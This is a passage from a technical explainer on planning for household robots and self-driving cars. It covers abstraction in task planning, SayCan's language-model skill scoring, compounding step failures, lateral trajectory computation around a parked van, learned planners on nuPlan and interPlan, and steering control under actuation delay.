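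All these methods can take a long time. In one of the survey's examples, five variables describing a robot, a pizza and a book have 600 possible combinations, and the number grows exponentially as variables are added. The planner must also make the continuous choices. With 20 grasps, 20 places to stand and 20 positions in the rack, there are 8,000 combinations for the mug alone. Testing them all at 0.05 s per check would take almost seven minutes. Planners save time by first testing whether the arm can reach, and leaving the slow collision checks until last.

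Deciding when to stop searching for a path is harder. Practical motion planners can find a path but cannot prove that none exists, so "the plate blocks the mug" means only that the software found no path in the time allowed. If it stops too early, the robot moves plates unnecessarily, and if it stops too late, it wastes time on an impossible grasp. One solution in the survey is to assume for the moment that the plate is in the way, keep searching in the background, and drop that assumption if a path turns up.

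The basic version of the problem also assumes that the robot knows the position and shape of every object and that each action works exactly as intended. These are strong assumptions for a kitchen. In 2019, Eppe and colleagues criticized research in this field for concentrating on planning and often leaving out physical execution, where sensor noise and slipping fingers matter.

### Downward refinement

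Shakey's software planned the steps first and the movements afterwards. According to Garrett and colleagues, it had no way to find another plan if the movements were impossible. Planning in this order works only if the planning levels have the property defined in *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991): whenever a detailed solution exists, every abstract plan can be completed in detail without going back to the abstract level. The mug task lacks this property, because the ten-step plan shows that a solution exists but the six-step plan cannot be completed.

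The property matters because planning in levels can greatly reduce the search. Suppose a robot can choose among five actions at every point and needs a plan nine actions long. A direct search may have to try 5⁹ sequences, almost two million. If the planner first looks for an abstract plan of three steps, it tries at most 5³ = 125 sequences. Expanding each step into three actions adds at most 3 × 125 = 375, for a total of 500.

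*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, a longer paper by Bacchus and Yang, examines what happens when some abstract plans cannot be completed. If only one in ten can be, the planner in this example needs about ten attempts on average, or 5,000 sequences, which is still far fewer than without abstraction. The saving disappears if the parts interact. When the choice of grasp affects the position in the rack, the planner may have to solve all three parts together, which again means searching nearly two million sequences. In experiments with two planners, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction helped only where most abstract plans could be completed, and elsewhere it sometimes made the planner slower.

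An abstract plan leaves out details such as sizes and distances, which often decide whether the plan works in a physical task. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a plan to put three objects in a box where they don't fit. They conclude that, in practice, it is rare for every abstract plan to be workable. Factories can come much closer to this because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains, engineers design the workspace along with the robot. If every part arrives in the same position with nothing in front of it, "pick up the part" works whenever its preconditions are true. A family could also keep the counter clear for a robot, but most people would expect it to handle clutter.

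### Language models as planners

A planner of this kind can't do anything with "I spilled my drink, can you help?" until someone has turned the request into a goal, with the pitfalls of translating instructions into logic. It also contains no general knowledge about kitchens beyond its operators. Language models have plenty of such knowledge, but they may propose a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, a system that limits the language model to choosing among skills the robot has already learned. It gives each skill a score:

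score = chance that the skill is the right next step × chance that it will succeed now

The first number is the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan, given the instruction and the steps so far. The second is the reward predicted by a network trained by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward). The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so this prediction estimates the skill's chance of success. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

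Suppose the robot is at the table next to a sponge, and the mug is out of sight on the counter. With invented numbers, three of its skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Right next step | Success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The language model alone would give the highest score to picking up the mug, which the robot cannot do from the table. Finding the mug has the highest product, so the robot does that first. The software then adds that skill to the text of the plan and scores the skills again, and the cycle repeats until "done" has the highest score.

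The plate blocking the mug is a harder case. With the dishwasher already open and the robot at the counter, picking up the mug might score 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, picking up the plate 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, and going to the dishwasher 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Going to the dishwasher scores highest, so the robot would leave without the mug. The language model receives only text, so it has no information about the plate, and the success estimate covers one skill at a time. Neither number reflects that moving the plate would make the grasp possible, which is the information a counterexample supplies in task and motion planning.

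Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using 15 objects and five known locations. They ran the tests in a real office kitchen and in a mock version of it, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people judged whether each plan was right and whether the robot then completed the task, and two of the three had to agree.

| Instructions | Mock kitchen: right plan | Mock kitchen: completed | Real kitchen: right plan | Real kitchen: completed |
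|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| 15 in plain, explicit wording | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| 15 long tasks | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |

Breaking up the instruction clearly helped these robots. A control network given the whole instruction completed none of the 101 instructions, although newer models that output motions directly have had far more training. The success estimates also helped, but how much depended on the task. According to the paper's introduction, they nearly double performance, but across all instructions they raised the share of correct plans from 67% to 84%. The gain was largest, from 18% to 64%, on instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, such as what the robot was already holding.

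Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and the rest to the success estimates. On long tasks, the language model often chose "done" too early, after the robot had brought only one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests that excluded something, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having it write a short explanation before choosing helped in a few published examples.

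The 2022 language model is long out of date, and a better one should make fewer of these mistakes. In the same tests, switching to a weaker model cut the share of long tasks with correct plans from 73% to 47%. But a better language model would not improve how well the arm carries out each step. The robot completed 7 of the 11 long tasks for which it had a correct plan, so perfect planning with the same skills would have raised its completion rate on long tasks to roughly 64%. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the plans were correct for all 21 test requests, and the robot completed a third of them.

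### Checking each step and planning again

The robot can also use an operator's effects as a list of things to check. After "pick up the mug", the robot should be holding the mug, and a force sensor in the fingers can help confirm it. *Object-Action Complexes* (Krüger, Geib and colleagues, 2011) made such checks part of every action's description. The software predicts the result, compares it with what the sensors measure afterwards, and records how often the prediction was right. With that record, a planner can choose a grasp that has worked 95 times in 100 over one that has worked 80 times in 100.

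If the check fails, the robot needs a new plan that starts from the current state, where the mug may be lying on its side. SayCan only partly does this. Its success estimates use the current camera image, so "put the mug in the rack" scores low if the hand is empty. But the text of the plan still lists "pick up the mug" as finished, which makes the language model less likely to choose it again. A follow-up system by Huang and colleagues added success or failure reports, scene descriptions and human comments to that text.

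*An Intelligence Architecture for Grounded Language Communication with Field Robots* (Howard, Stump and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that turn an instruction into a behaviour tree, a branching program that puts actions in order and specifies what happens when one succeeds or fails. The robots can prevent some mistakes that would be harder to repair later. If an instruction could refer to more than one object, the robot first asks the operator which one is meant. It can also handle an object to find out whether it is full or empty, which would help it avoid a spill when turning a mug upside down.

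Sifakis considers planning the weak point of today's AI agents, which he says can plan only in static environments, as fixed sequences of actions. Choosing each step from a new camera image goes somewhat further, but it doesn't prepare the robot for what others may do. To prepare for that, the planner has to include actions in its surroundings that the robot can't control, as in the graph for the car and the van. With five possible actions and three responses to each, looking ten steps ahead means 15¹⁰ branches, about 580 billion, while looking three steps ahead means only 3,375.

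### How errors compound

Even a reliable robot often fails at long tasks, because every step has to work. If each of the ten steps with the mug and the plate succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

Sifakis makes the same calculation for language models that translate questions into database queries. Their accuracy is generally below 90%, so a task with ten queries would succeed at most about 35% of the time. At 90% accuracy per step, the six-step plan for an unobstructed mug would succeed 53% of the time, so a badly placed plate lowers the robot's chance of success by 18 percentage points.

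Retrying failed steps makes the whole task much more likely to succeed. If the robot can retry each failed step once and the two attempts are independent, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time.

The robot has to notice that it failed before it can try again. If it detects only 80% of its failures, each step succeeds 97.2% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 75% of the time. A missed failure early on can also waste all the later steps. For example, a robot that doesn't notice it failed to grasp an object may go on to lower its empty hand into the rack.

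Second attempts also often fail for the same reason as the first. If the camera can't detect a glass mug, it will miss it again a moment later. Suppose half of the failures have a lasting cause, so that trying again never helps, and the robot overcomes the other half 90% of the time. Each step then succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole task 57%, far below the expected 90%. Trying something different, such as another grasp or a view from the other side, is better than repeating the same movement.

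Shared causes of failure can also make the 35% figure too pessimistic. If poor lighting ruined every step in one kitchen out of ten and nothing went wrong in the other nine, each step would succeed 90% of the time, and so would the whole task. Retries would be useless in that case. Predicting how often a robot will complete a long task therefore requires testing the whole task, not just measuring how often single steps succeed.

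A robot can't always retry a failed step. It can close its fingers again if they miss the mug, but it can't pick up a mug that has shattered on the floor. In general, a robot can retry a transient goal as long as the failed attempt has not broken an invariant goal. A car that finds too little room beside the van can stop and wait for a better moment if it has not yet touched the van.

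## Turning "go around the obstacle" into a trajectory

To go around an obstacle at 10 m/s, a car needs a trajectory, which gives its planned position, heading and speed at every moment of the next few seconds. A list of steps such as "move left, pass, move back" is too coarse. The planning software computes the trajectory from the state estimate and the goals, and replaces it about ten times a second as new data arrive.

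### Measuring along the lane and across it

On a map with axes pointing north and east, "stay in the lane" becomes a complicated condition when the road bends. Many road planners therefore use Frenet coordinates, which give a position as the distance s along a reference line, such as the lane centre, and the sideways offset d from that line, with left positive. In these coordinates, the lane is a straight strip from d = −1.75 m to d = +1.75 m, even where the road bends. The van is a block that begins at s = 40 m, with its left edge at d = −0.75 m.

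These coordinates also split the problem into two simpler ones. *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform* (2021) describes how Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, plans movement along the lane separately from movement across it. Apollo then combines the two and converts the result back to map positions.

The conversion has to correct for bends. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 m, a car 0.70 m to the left of the lane centre follows a circle with a radius of 49.3 m, so it drives only 98.6% of the distance measured along the centre. Werling, Ziegler and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame*, derive the correction factor 1 − κd, where κ is one over the radius and d is the car's offset from the centre. They plan the offset as a function of time at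 normal speeds, but as a function of distance at very low speeds, because a car can't move sideways without rolling forward.

### Choosing a side before computing a path

The planner first has to choose between passing on the left, passing on the right, following the van and stopping behind it. Suppose the van is 2 m wide. To pass on the left with a gap of 0.5 m, the car needs an offset of +0.70 m. To pass on the right, it needs −4.20 m, which would probably put it on the pavement. At any offset in between, the car would hit the van or pass too close to it.

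A path optimiser starts with a rough path and improves it through small changes. Any series of small changes that leads from the right-hand path to the left-hand one goes through the van, so the path stays on the side where it started, even if the other side is much better. Averaging the two paths doesn't help either, because halfway between +0.70 m and −4.20 m is −1.75 m, the middle of the van.

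A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The free space around the van isn't convex, but the space on each side of it can be. Once the planner has chosen a side, it can set up a problem in which a path that no small change improves (a local optimum) is also the best path overall. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes left and right as two local optima. Its planner searches for a rough path first, so that the smoothing program receives only one side.

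Other traffic means the car has to choose when to pass as well. If a lorry is coming the other way, the car can pass the van before the lorry arrives or after it has gone, but a compromise would put the car and the lorry beside the van at the same moment. Each obstacle that can be passed on either side doubles the number of combinations, so ten obstacles give 1,024, though most of these are impossible or obviously bad. In a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Taş (2014) argues that a car must select the best of these combinations to achieve the best motion.

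### The path past the van

Choosing to pass on the left converts the directive into bounds on the car's offset. The van's left edge is at −0.75 m, so adding the 0.5 m gap and half the car's width (0.95 m) gives a minimum offset of +0.70 m. At that offset, the car's left side is at 1.65 m, 0.10 m inside the lane.

| Stretch of road | Lowest offset | Highest offset |
|---|---|---|
| Before the van | −0.80 m | +0.80 m |
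| Beside the van | +0.70 m | +0.80 m |
| Beyond the van | −0.80 m | +0.80 m |

The car needs a smooth curve from 0 to D = 0.70 m. It should start and end with no sideways speed and no sideways acceleration, so that the passengers don't feel a jolt. Together with the two offsets, that makes six conditions, and a polynomial with six coefficients can meet them all. With T as the duration and τ as the fraction of T that has passed, the solution is:

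d = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

Differentiating twice gives the sideways acceleration:

(D/T²)(60τ − 180τ² + 120τ³)

The lateral acceleration is largest at τ ≈ 0.21, where it equals 5.77·D/T². With D = 0.70 m and T = 3 s, the peak is 5.77 × 0.70 / 9 = 0.45 m/s², less than a twentieth of gravity. At 10 m/s, that corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 220 m, which any car can drive.

The distance is tighter. In clear air, the sensors first detect the van at 40 m. The car travels 4.8 m on average while confirming the detection and another 3 m while responding, which leaves 32.2 m. The 3 s curve uses 30 m of that. The car can keep its speed of 10 m/s, although slowing down would give it time to measure the gap again.

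A car also takes up more width when it turns than when it drives straight. Halfway through the curve, the car points about 2.5° to the left, which puts its front left corner roughly 0.12 m further out. Fan and colleagues therefore apply the bounds to the corners of the car. The lower bound of 0.70 m must also apply until the rear bumper has passed the far end of the van. The car can then follow the same curve in the opposite direction to return to the lane centre.

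### How a sensor error becomes a legal question

Now suppose the designer adds 0.3 m to the gap to allow for perception error. The smallest allowed offset beside the van rises to 1.00 m, but the largest offset that keeps the car in its lane is still 0.80 m, so no path meets both bounds. A car at 1.00 m would be 0.20 m over the line.

The manoeuvre remains easy, with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.64 m/s². The difficulty is deciding whether the car may cross the line, which depends on the road marking and local law. Sifakis (2026) distinguishes physical constraints, which nothing can violate, from norms, which an agent can violate at the risk of a sanction. The van imposes a physical constraint and the line imposes a norm, but a planner that stores both as bounds on the offset treats them alike.

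Apollo's planner treats traffic rules as non-negotiable and decisions such as passing or yielding as negotiable. If its rules forbid crossing this line, the car has to wait until the van leaves. A designer who ranks the rules could instead put clearance above lane keeping. Better sensing would remove the conflict, because the car can stay in its lane if the error allowance is 0.10 m or less.

Crossing by 0.20 m also affects oncoming traffic. An oncoming car of the same width, in the middle of a lane of the same width, would pass with 0.6 m to spare. A lorry 2.5 m wide would pass with only 0.3 m, so the autonomous car should wait for it. Allowing for sensor error therefore requires the system to predict another driver's movements as well as calculate distances.

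### The same van in fog on a wet road

On a wet road, the tyres might supply at most half the acceleration of gravity, about 4.9 m/s², for braking and steering combined. This limit is an assumption, since grip varies with the tyres and the surface. In fog, if the detector finds the van in half the frames, the software confirms it at an average distance of 11 m. The vehicle travels 3 m during the 0.3 s response, which leaves 8 m.

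At 10 m/s the car covers those 8 m in 0.8 s. The curve to an offset of 0.70 m would need 5.77 × 0.70 / 0.8² = 6.3 m/s², more than the tyres can supply. Stopping would take 10² / (2 × 4.9) = 10.2 m, more than the 8 m left. If the car only brakes, it hits the van at about 4.6 m/s (17 km/h).

A smaller swerve can still prevent the collision. Within the limit of 4.9 m/s², the same curve reaches an offset of 0.54 m in 0.8 s, which leaves a gap of 0.34 m. This falls short of the 0.5 m clearance goal and allows for a perception error of at most 0.34 m, but it is better than hitting the van. A planner that treats 0.5 m as a hard limit would find no path and brake instead.

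*Trajectory Planning for Collision Avoidance in Urban Scenarios*, a thesis on automated evasive manoeuvres, requires an emergency trajectory to avoid the obstacle and stay within the limits of the vehicle's dynamics. Under those limits, the full swerve to 0.70 m on this road takes 0.91 s at any speed, so the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 20 m/s, the swerve would need 18 m and the stop 41 m. Swerving therefore matters more on fast roads, provided that the space beside the obstacle is free.

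The highest speed v at which the car could have stopped follows from adding up the distances. Confirmation takes 1.4 s on average and the response takes 0.3 s, so:

1.4v + 0.3v + v²/9.8 = 25

The solution is about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), only 0.6 m/s below the car's original speed. That is still unsafe, because it assumes an average delay. Even if misses are independent, the software needs more than the average 14 frames on about 35% of approaches, and on those the car could not stop in time. Stopping on 95% of approaches would require about 5.4 m/s (19 km/h), close to the fog speed limit of 5 m/s worked out earlier. The calculation also leaves no gap between the car and the van, and makes no allowance for a road more slippery than assumed. A few metres of margin or slightly less grip would lower the speed further.

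### Sampling curves

Werling and colleagues generate many candidate curves and select the best valid one. They use polynomials like the one above because these have the least total squared jerk of any movement between given start and end states in a given time. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as roughness.

Each sideways candidate has its own end offset and duration. Its cost is a weighted sum of the squared jerk, the duration and the square of the final offset. For the move past the van, the jerk part is 720D²/T⁵. With weights of 1 for jerk and duration, and without the part for the final offset, which is the same for all four candidates, the costs are:

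| Duration | Jerk cost | Total cost | Gap on reaching the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 11.0 | 13.0 | 0.50 m |
| 3 s | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.50 m |
| 4 s | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.46 m |
| 5 s | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.33 m |

The 4 s curve scores best, but the car would reach the van before completing it, leaving a gap 0.04 m too small, so the planner selects the 3 s curve. In the full method, the planner combines every sideways candidate with every candidate for movement along the lane and discards combinations that accelerate too hard, turn too tightly or hit something.

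When the car replans repeatedly, small differences between successive plans can make it overshoot its target, and replanning less often makes the overshoot worse. Werling and colleagues make candidate plans end at fixed clock times, such as every full second, so that the rest of the previous plan is always among the new candidates. If nothing has changed, it is still the best one. They ran the planner every 100 ms on a real car, Junior, but without obstacles. They tested obstacle avoidance only in a motorway simulation because of the danger.

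A planner that samples too few curves can miss an obvious solution. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner described in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), compares 15 proposals, which combine five target speeds with offsets of −1, 0 and +1 m. An offset between 0.70 and 0.80 m would take the car past the obstacle within its lane, but none of the proposals has one. Even with perfect sensors, the car would have to take the +1 m proposal and cross the line by 0.20 m.

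### Optimising the path, then the speed

Apollo's 2018 planner uses sampling only for the first, rough path. It places rows of points across the road ahead, connects them with curves and adds up penalties for roughness, closeness to obstacles and distance from the lane centre. Dynamic programming then selects the path with the lowest total penalty, building it from the best partial paths. This path determines which side of each obstacle the car passes on.

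The rough path also defines a corridor, within which the planner computes a smooth path by quadratic programming. This method minimises a sum of squares subject to linear bounds, which software can do quickly and reliably. Fan and colleagues check the bounds at about a hundred points. They report average times of 3 ms for solving the problem and less than 100 ms for the whole planner, which would fit within the example's response time of 0.3 s.

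The first search can still fail in narrow places. The van's corridor runs from 0.70 to 0.80 m, so a search with points 0.5 m apart across the lane finds no path through it, because the nearest offsets are 0.5 and 1.0 m. With points 0.25 m apart, the search finds a path at 0.75 m. The smoothing step can't correct a missed path because it only improves a rough path that the search has already found.

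Once the path is set, the planner computes the speed in the same two stages. On a graph of distance against time, it marks when other road users will occupy each part of the path, then finds a course that avoids the marked areas. Planning path and speed separately saves a lot of computation, but the best path can depend on the speed. In one example, the car and an oncoming obstacle both travel at 10 m/s and would meet 40 m ahead. The planner shifts the path to the right at that point and slows the car to 5 m/s for the pass. At the lower speed they meet at 30 m, so the shift is in the wrong place. The planner then moves the shift to 30 m and lets the car accelerate by the 40 m mark.

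By May 2018, Apollo cars had driven about 68,000 km with this planner (Fan and colleagues). The distance shows that it worked in real traffic, but we can infer little about its safety without a count of interventions.

Model predictive control, a third approach, optimises the commands instead of the shape of the path. The software uses a model of how the car responds to find the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first command and starts again. With a horizon of 3 s and steps of 0.1 s, it has to find 30 steering values and 30 accelerations. The model includes the car's limits, so the car can make the resulting movement as long as the model is right. If the model used dry-road grip in the fog example, the software could command the impossible 6.3 m/s² swerve. The optimiser also can't switch from one side of the van to the other, so the side must again be chosen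 beforehand.

### Planners that learn from recorded driving

Learned planners replace the hand-written costs with a neural network trained on recorded driving. The ones compared here take a state estimate with the positions of vehicles, lanes and signals, rather than camera images, and output a trajectory. Many are diffusion planners, which start with random noise and remove it in several steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Because the noise differs each time, the same planner can produce a path around the van on one run and a stop behind it on another.

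Researchers often compare planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. According to *PC-Diffuser* (2026), the score starts as a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). Violations such as an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area then halve the score or reduce it to zero. A drive that fails only on comfort gets 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100.

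The related interPlan benchmark is closer to the van problem. It has 335 handcrafted scenarios with a lot of interaction (*G2DP*, 2026), including parked vehicles, overtaking and jaywalkers. Le Large and colleagues list closed-loop results on both benchmarks, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car:

| Planner | Method | nuPlan (Val14) | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive, replayed | No planning | 80.32 | 14.76 |
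| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with added rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | Selects between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.18 | 54.10 |

On ordinary scenes, a few good rules beat most networks trained on many hours of driving. GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner trained by reinforcement learning, is an exception, scoring 93.8 on Val14. All the scores drop sharply on harder scenes. The replayed human drive does worst on interPlan because it cannot respond to anything that wasn't in the original recording.

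Learned planners do better than rule-based ones in scenes where rules struggle. On the non-reactive version of a difficult nuPlan subset, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports scores of 75.99 for the learned Diffusion Planner and 65.08 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. The subset consists of scenes that are hard for rule-based planners, so they were likely to do badly there. Averaged over six nuPlan settings, *ExecDiffuser*'s own diffusion planner scores 85.62 and PDM-Closed 84.49, so neither is clearly ahead overall.

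In *GRID-Planner*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) further trained a diffusion planner on trajectories it generated. They penalised trajectories that came close to other road users, strayed from the lane centre, exceeded the speed limit or moved jerkily, and gave more weight to the better ones. The resulting planner had the best overall interPlan score in their comparison, 57.25, but it scored 58.77 on passing parked vehicles, slightly below the older Diffusion Planner's 60.48. One possible reason is that passing a parked vehicle requires leaving the lane centre, which the training penalised.

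Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Yang and colleagues give Diffusion Planner 52.90 on interPlan, more than twice the 24.71 in the table, so the two groups must have run the test differently. Their collision figures are more informative because both come from the same set-up. The extra training reduced the collision rate from 7.8% to 5.0%, which is a real improvement, but a car that collides in one scenario out of twenty is not fit for the road. Sifakis attributes this kind of shortfall to reinforcement learning itself, which optimises the average reward and can therefore help a car reach a transient goal, but doesn't guarantee that it will always respect an invariant one.

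Mosaic adds a separate check to address this. Each of its two planners proposes a trajectory, and the software rejects any that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within 2 s. It scores the rest and selects the best, or makes an emergency stop if none remains. On nuPlan, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, while the combination caused 16. The decision is also easy to trace because the software records which proposal it rejected and why.

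The check depends on its assumptions about the road. Mosaic's emergency stop assumes braking at 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 6.25 m, within the 8 m left in the fog example, but the wet road allows only 4.9 m/s². At 20 m/s, a 2 s warning gives the car 40 m, but it needs 47 m to respond and stop on the wet road. The check would approve the trajectory until it was too late to stop.

### Planning for what others may do

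The planners above mostly predict one future for each road user, plan for it and replan when the prediction turns out to be wrong. In 2018, Sifakis described a more demanding kind of plan: a tree in which the system's actions alternate with those of its surroundings. After each move of the car, the tree branches for everything the other road users might do next, and the plan must include a response for each branch. His 2026 paper adds that the invariant goals must hold on every branch while the transient goals stay within reach.

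Suppose the car needs an offset of 1.00 m and a lorry is approaching. A sequence plan might be "move left, let the lorry slow down, pass the van", which works if the lorry slows down. A tree plan would be "start moving left; if the lorry is far enough away at the decision point, pass the van; otherwise, stop behind it".

With braking at 4 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 s, the car needs 15.5 m to stop. The decision point is therefore 15.5 m from the van, the last point at which the car can still choose to stop before reaching it. On a 3 s curve that ends at the van, the car's offset at that point is 0.47 m. Its left side is still 0.33 m inside the lane, so the lorry can pass safely if the car stops there.

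To pass, the car has to cover those 15.5 m plus the length of the van (5 m) and its own length (4.5 m). This adds up to 25 m, which takes 2.5 s at 10 m/s. An oncoming lorry at the same speed also covers 25 m in that time, so it must be at least 50 m away when the car is at the decision point, and somewhat further to give the car time to move back into its lane.

As with the household robot, the number of branches grows too fast for a full tree, so planners look only a few seconds ahead and, as Sifakis notes, use heuristics or prepared plan skeletons. Replanning ten times a second is a reasonable substitute as long as the car still has a safe option when it discovers a prediction was wrong. Replanning alone doesn't ensure this, so the designer has to require every plan to keep the car able to stop until the decision point.

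### Signs of a failing plan

The easiest failure to recognise is switching between two manoeuvres. The corridor beside the van is only 0.10 m wide. If the measured width has a typical error of 0.1 m and each measurement is independent, the planner will find no corridor in about 16% of plans. At ten plans a second, it would switch from passing to stopping and back more than once a second. An obstacle in the middle of a wide lane can similarly make the planner switch between passing on the left and passing on the right. The two commands then partly cancel out, and the car moves towards the obstacle.

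In the recorded data, this problem appears as a planned offset that jumps while the estimated position of the van hardly changes. Planners can prevent it by keeping the current choice unless another is better by a set margin, but a large margin also delays the response when a door does open. Steady plans also help other drivers, who can work out what the car will do only from its movement.

A car can also stop behind the van and never leave. Werling and colleagues set a following car's target position behind the vehicle ahead, at a fixed distance plus an amount that grows with that vehicle's speed. A parked van's speed is zero, so the target position never moves. The planner is carrying out its "follow" mode correctly, but that mode was the wrong choice. A useful warning sign is a "follow" decision for an object that hasn't moved for, say, 20 s while other traffic drives around it.

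Stopping too close to the van makes this failure permanent. A car 3 m behind the van would need a turning radius of about 2.2 m to reach an offset of 0.70 m. With a minimum radius of 5.5 m, a car needs roughly 4.7 m of road to make that move. Apollo's planner allows reversing only for parking and other specified situations, so a car that stopped at 3 m would be stuck even after the planner corrected its decision.

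Mosaic discourages waiting by lowering the score of any trajectory that makes too little progress. A trajectory that covers a tenth of the expected distance loses half its score. Such a penalty also favours passing in doubtful cases. Fan and colleagues describe the same conflict between safety and progress in lane changes, where strict rules make the car safer but leave it unable to get through.

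The most dangerous failure is misjudging an oncoming driver. Suppose the lorry is 55 m away at the decision point and the planner estimates its speed at 10 m/s. At that speed the lorry only has to be 50 m away, so the car goes. If the lorry is actually travelling at 15 m/s, it had to be at least 62.5 m away. The two vehicles meet after 2.2 s, when the car's rear bumper is still 3 m short of the far end of the van.

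A planner with this weakness may still score well in simulation. In nuPlan's reactive mode, a car-following model adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to the traffic ahead of them, so it doesn't represent a driver who speeds up to get through first. On the road, the error appears as a predicted meeting point that moves closer with every new plan, or as braking that the planner predicted but the radar never measures. The planner can detect both by comparing its earlier predictions with new measurements, but it has to do so while the car is still more than 15.5 m from the van.

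## Turning a trajectory into steering, braking and motor commands

The trajectory past the van specifies where the car should be at every moment, but the steering motor takes only an angle and the brakes only a pressure. Control software converts the trajectory into these commands and keeps correcting them, because no car responds exactly as calculated.

### From curvature to a steering angle

The kinematic bicycle model treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. It assumes that each wheel rolls in the direction it points, without sliding sideways. The car then turns around the point where the lines through the two axles meet. The wheelbase and the turning radius at the rear axle are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and curvature is one over the radius, so:

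steering angle = arctan(wheelbase × curvature)

In the 3 s manoeuvre, the sideways acceleration peaks at 0.45 m/s². Dividing this by the square of the speed gives a curvature of 0.0045 per metre. The wheelbase is 2.8 m, so the front wheels turn by arctan(2.8 × 0.0045), or about 0.7°. They point 0.7° left after 0.6 s, straight ahead after 1.5 s and 0.7° right after 2.4 s.

If the car simply played back this list of angles, a steering misalignment of 0.1° would add a constant sideways acceleration of 0.06 m/s² and move the car 0.28 m off its path in 3 s. That would take it out of the corridor beside the van, which is only 0.10 m wide.

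### A tracking law

A tracking law computes the steering angle from the car's current position relative to the path. One of the simplest is the Stanley controller, which Festl and Stolz (2025), in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, use as a test case:

steering angle = heading error + arctan(k × e / v)

The heading error is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the path, e is the distance from the front axle to the path, and v is the speed. Both errors are positive when the car needs to steer left. The designer chooses the gain k, which sets how strongly the car corrects.

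The first term turns the front wheels parallel to the path, so on a bend it automatically produces the bicycle model's angle. The second term turns them towards the path. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 0.1 m to the right of its path, and k is 1 per second, the second term is arctan(0.01), or 0.57° to the left. This is almost as large as the biggest steering angle in the manoeuvre.

At first the car closes the distance at k × e = 0.1 m/s, then more slowly as the error shrinks, so 0.037 m remains after 1 s. With k = 3, the correction starts at 1.7° and only 0.005 m remains after 1 s. The law also limits the error from the misaligned steering. With k = 1, the car settles 0.017 m from its path, where the correction cancels the 0.1° misalignment.

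### How delay turns a correction into an oscillation

Delay limits how high the gain can be. Suppose 0.3 s passes between a measurement and the movement of the wheels. When the car reaches the path, its wheels are still responding to a measurement taken 0.3 s earlier, when the car was to the right of the path. It therefore crosses to the left, and the correction for that is late too. These swings die out if the gain is low but grow if it is high.

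For small errors in the bicycle model, the swings grow or shrink as e^(st), where s solves

s² + [(a + k)s + ak]e^(−sT) = 0

Here a is the speed divided by the wheelbase, and T is the delay. The table gives the delay at which the swings stop shrinking for the example car at 10 m/s.

| Gain k (per second) | Time to cut the error to 37%, without delay | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 s | 0.36 s |
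| 1 | 1 s | 0.30 s |
| 3 | 0.33 s | 0.20 s |

With a delay of 0.3 s, a gain of 1 is at the limit, and a gain of 3 would send the car weaving out of its lane. Slowing to 5 m/s raises the delay limit for a gain of 1 to 0.47 s.

Festl and Stolz simulated the Stanley controller and two other control laws at 1 m/s with a 0.4 s delay. All three made the car oscillate around its path, and tuning a law to reach the path faster made the effect of the delay worse. A lower gain reduces the oscillation but leaves the car off its path for longer.

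A predictor avoids this trade-off. It starts from the latest measurement, applies the commands that the software has sent but the wheels have not yet carried out, and uses the bicycle model to compute where the car will be when the next command takes effect. The tracking law then uses that position. In an idealised simulation with a known delay of 1 s, the car drove the same path as without delay, but 1 s later. In simulation, the method also improved tracking when the assumed delay was wrong. A predictor can't account for a gust of wind that no sensor has measured yet.

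Overestimating the delay also causes problems. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021) simulated a car avoiding a stationary obstacle. Compensating for the longest possible delay kept the car safe but made it overshoot its path significantly. Using a local estimate of the delay reduced the overshoot.

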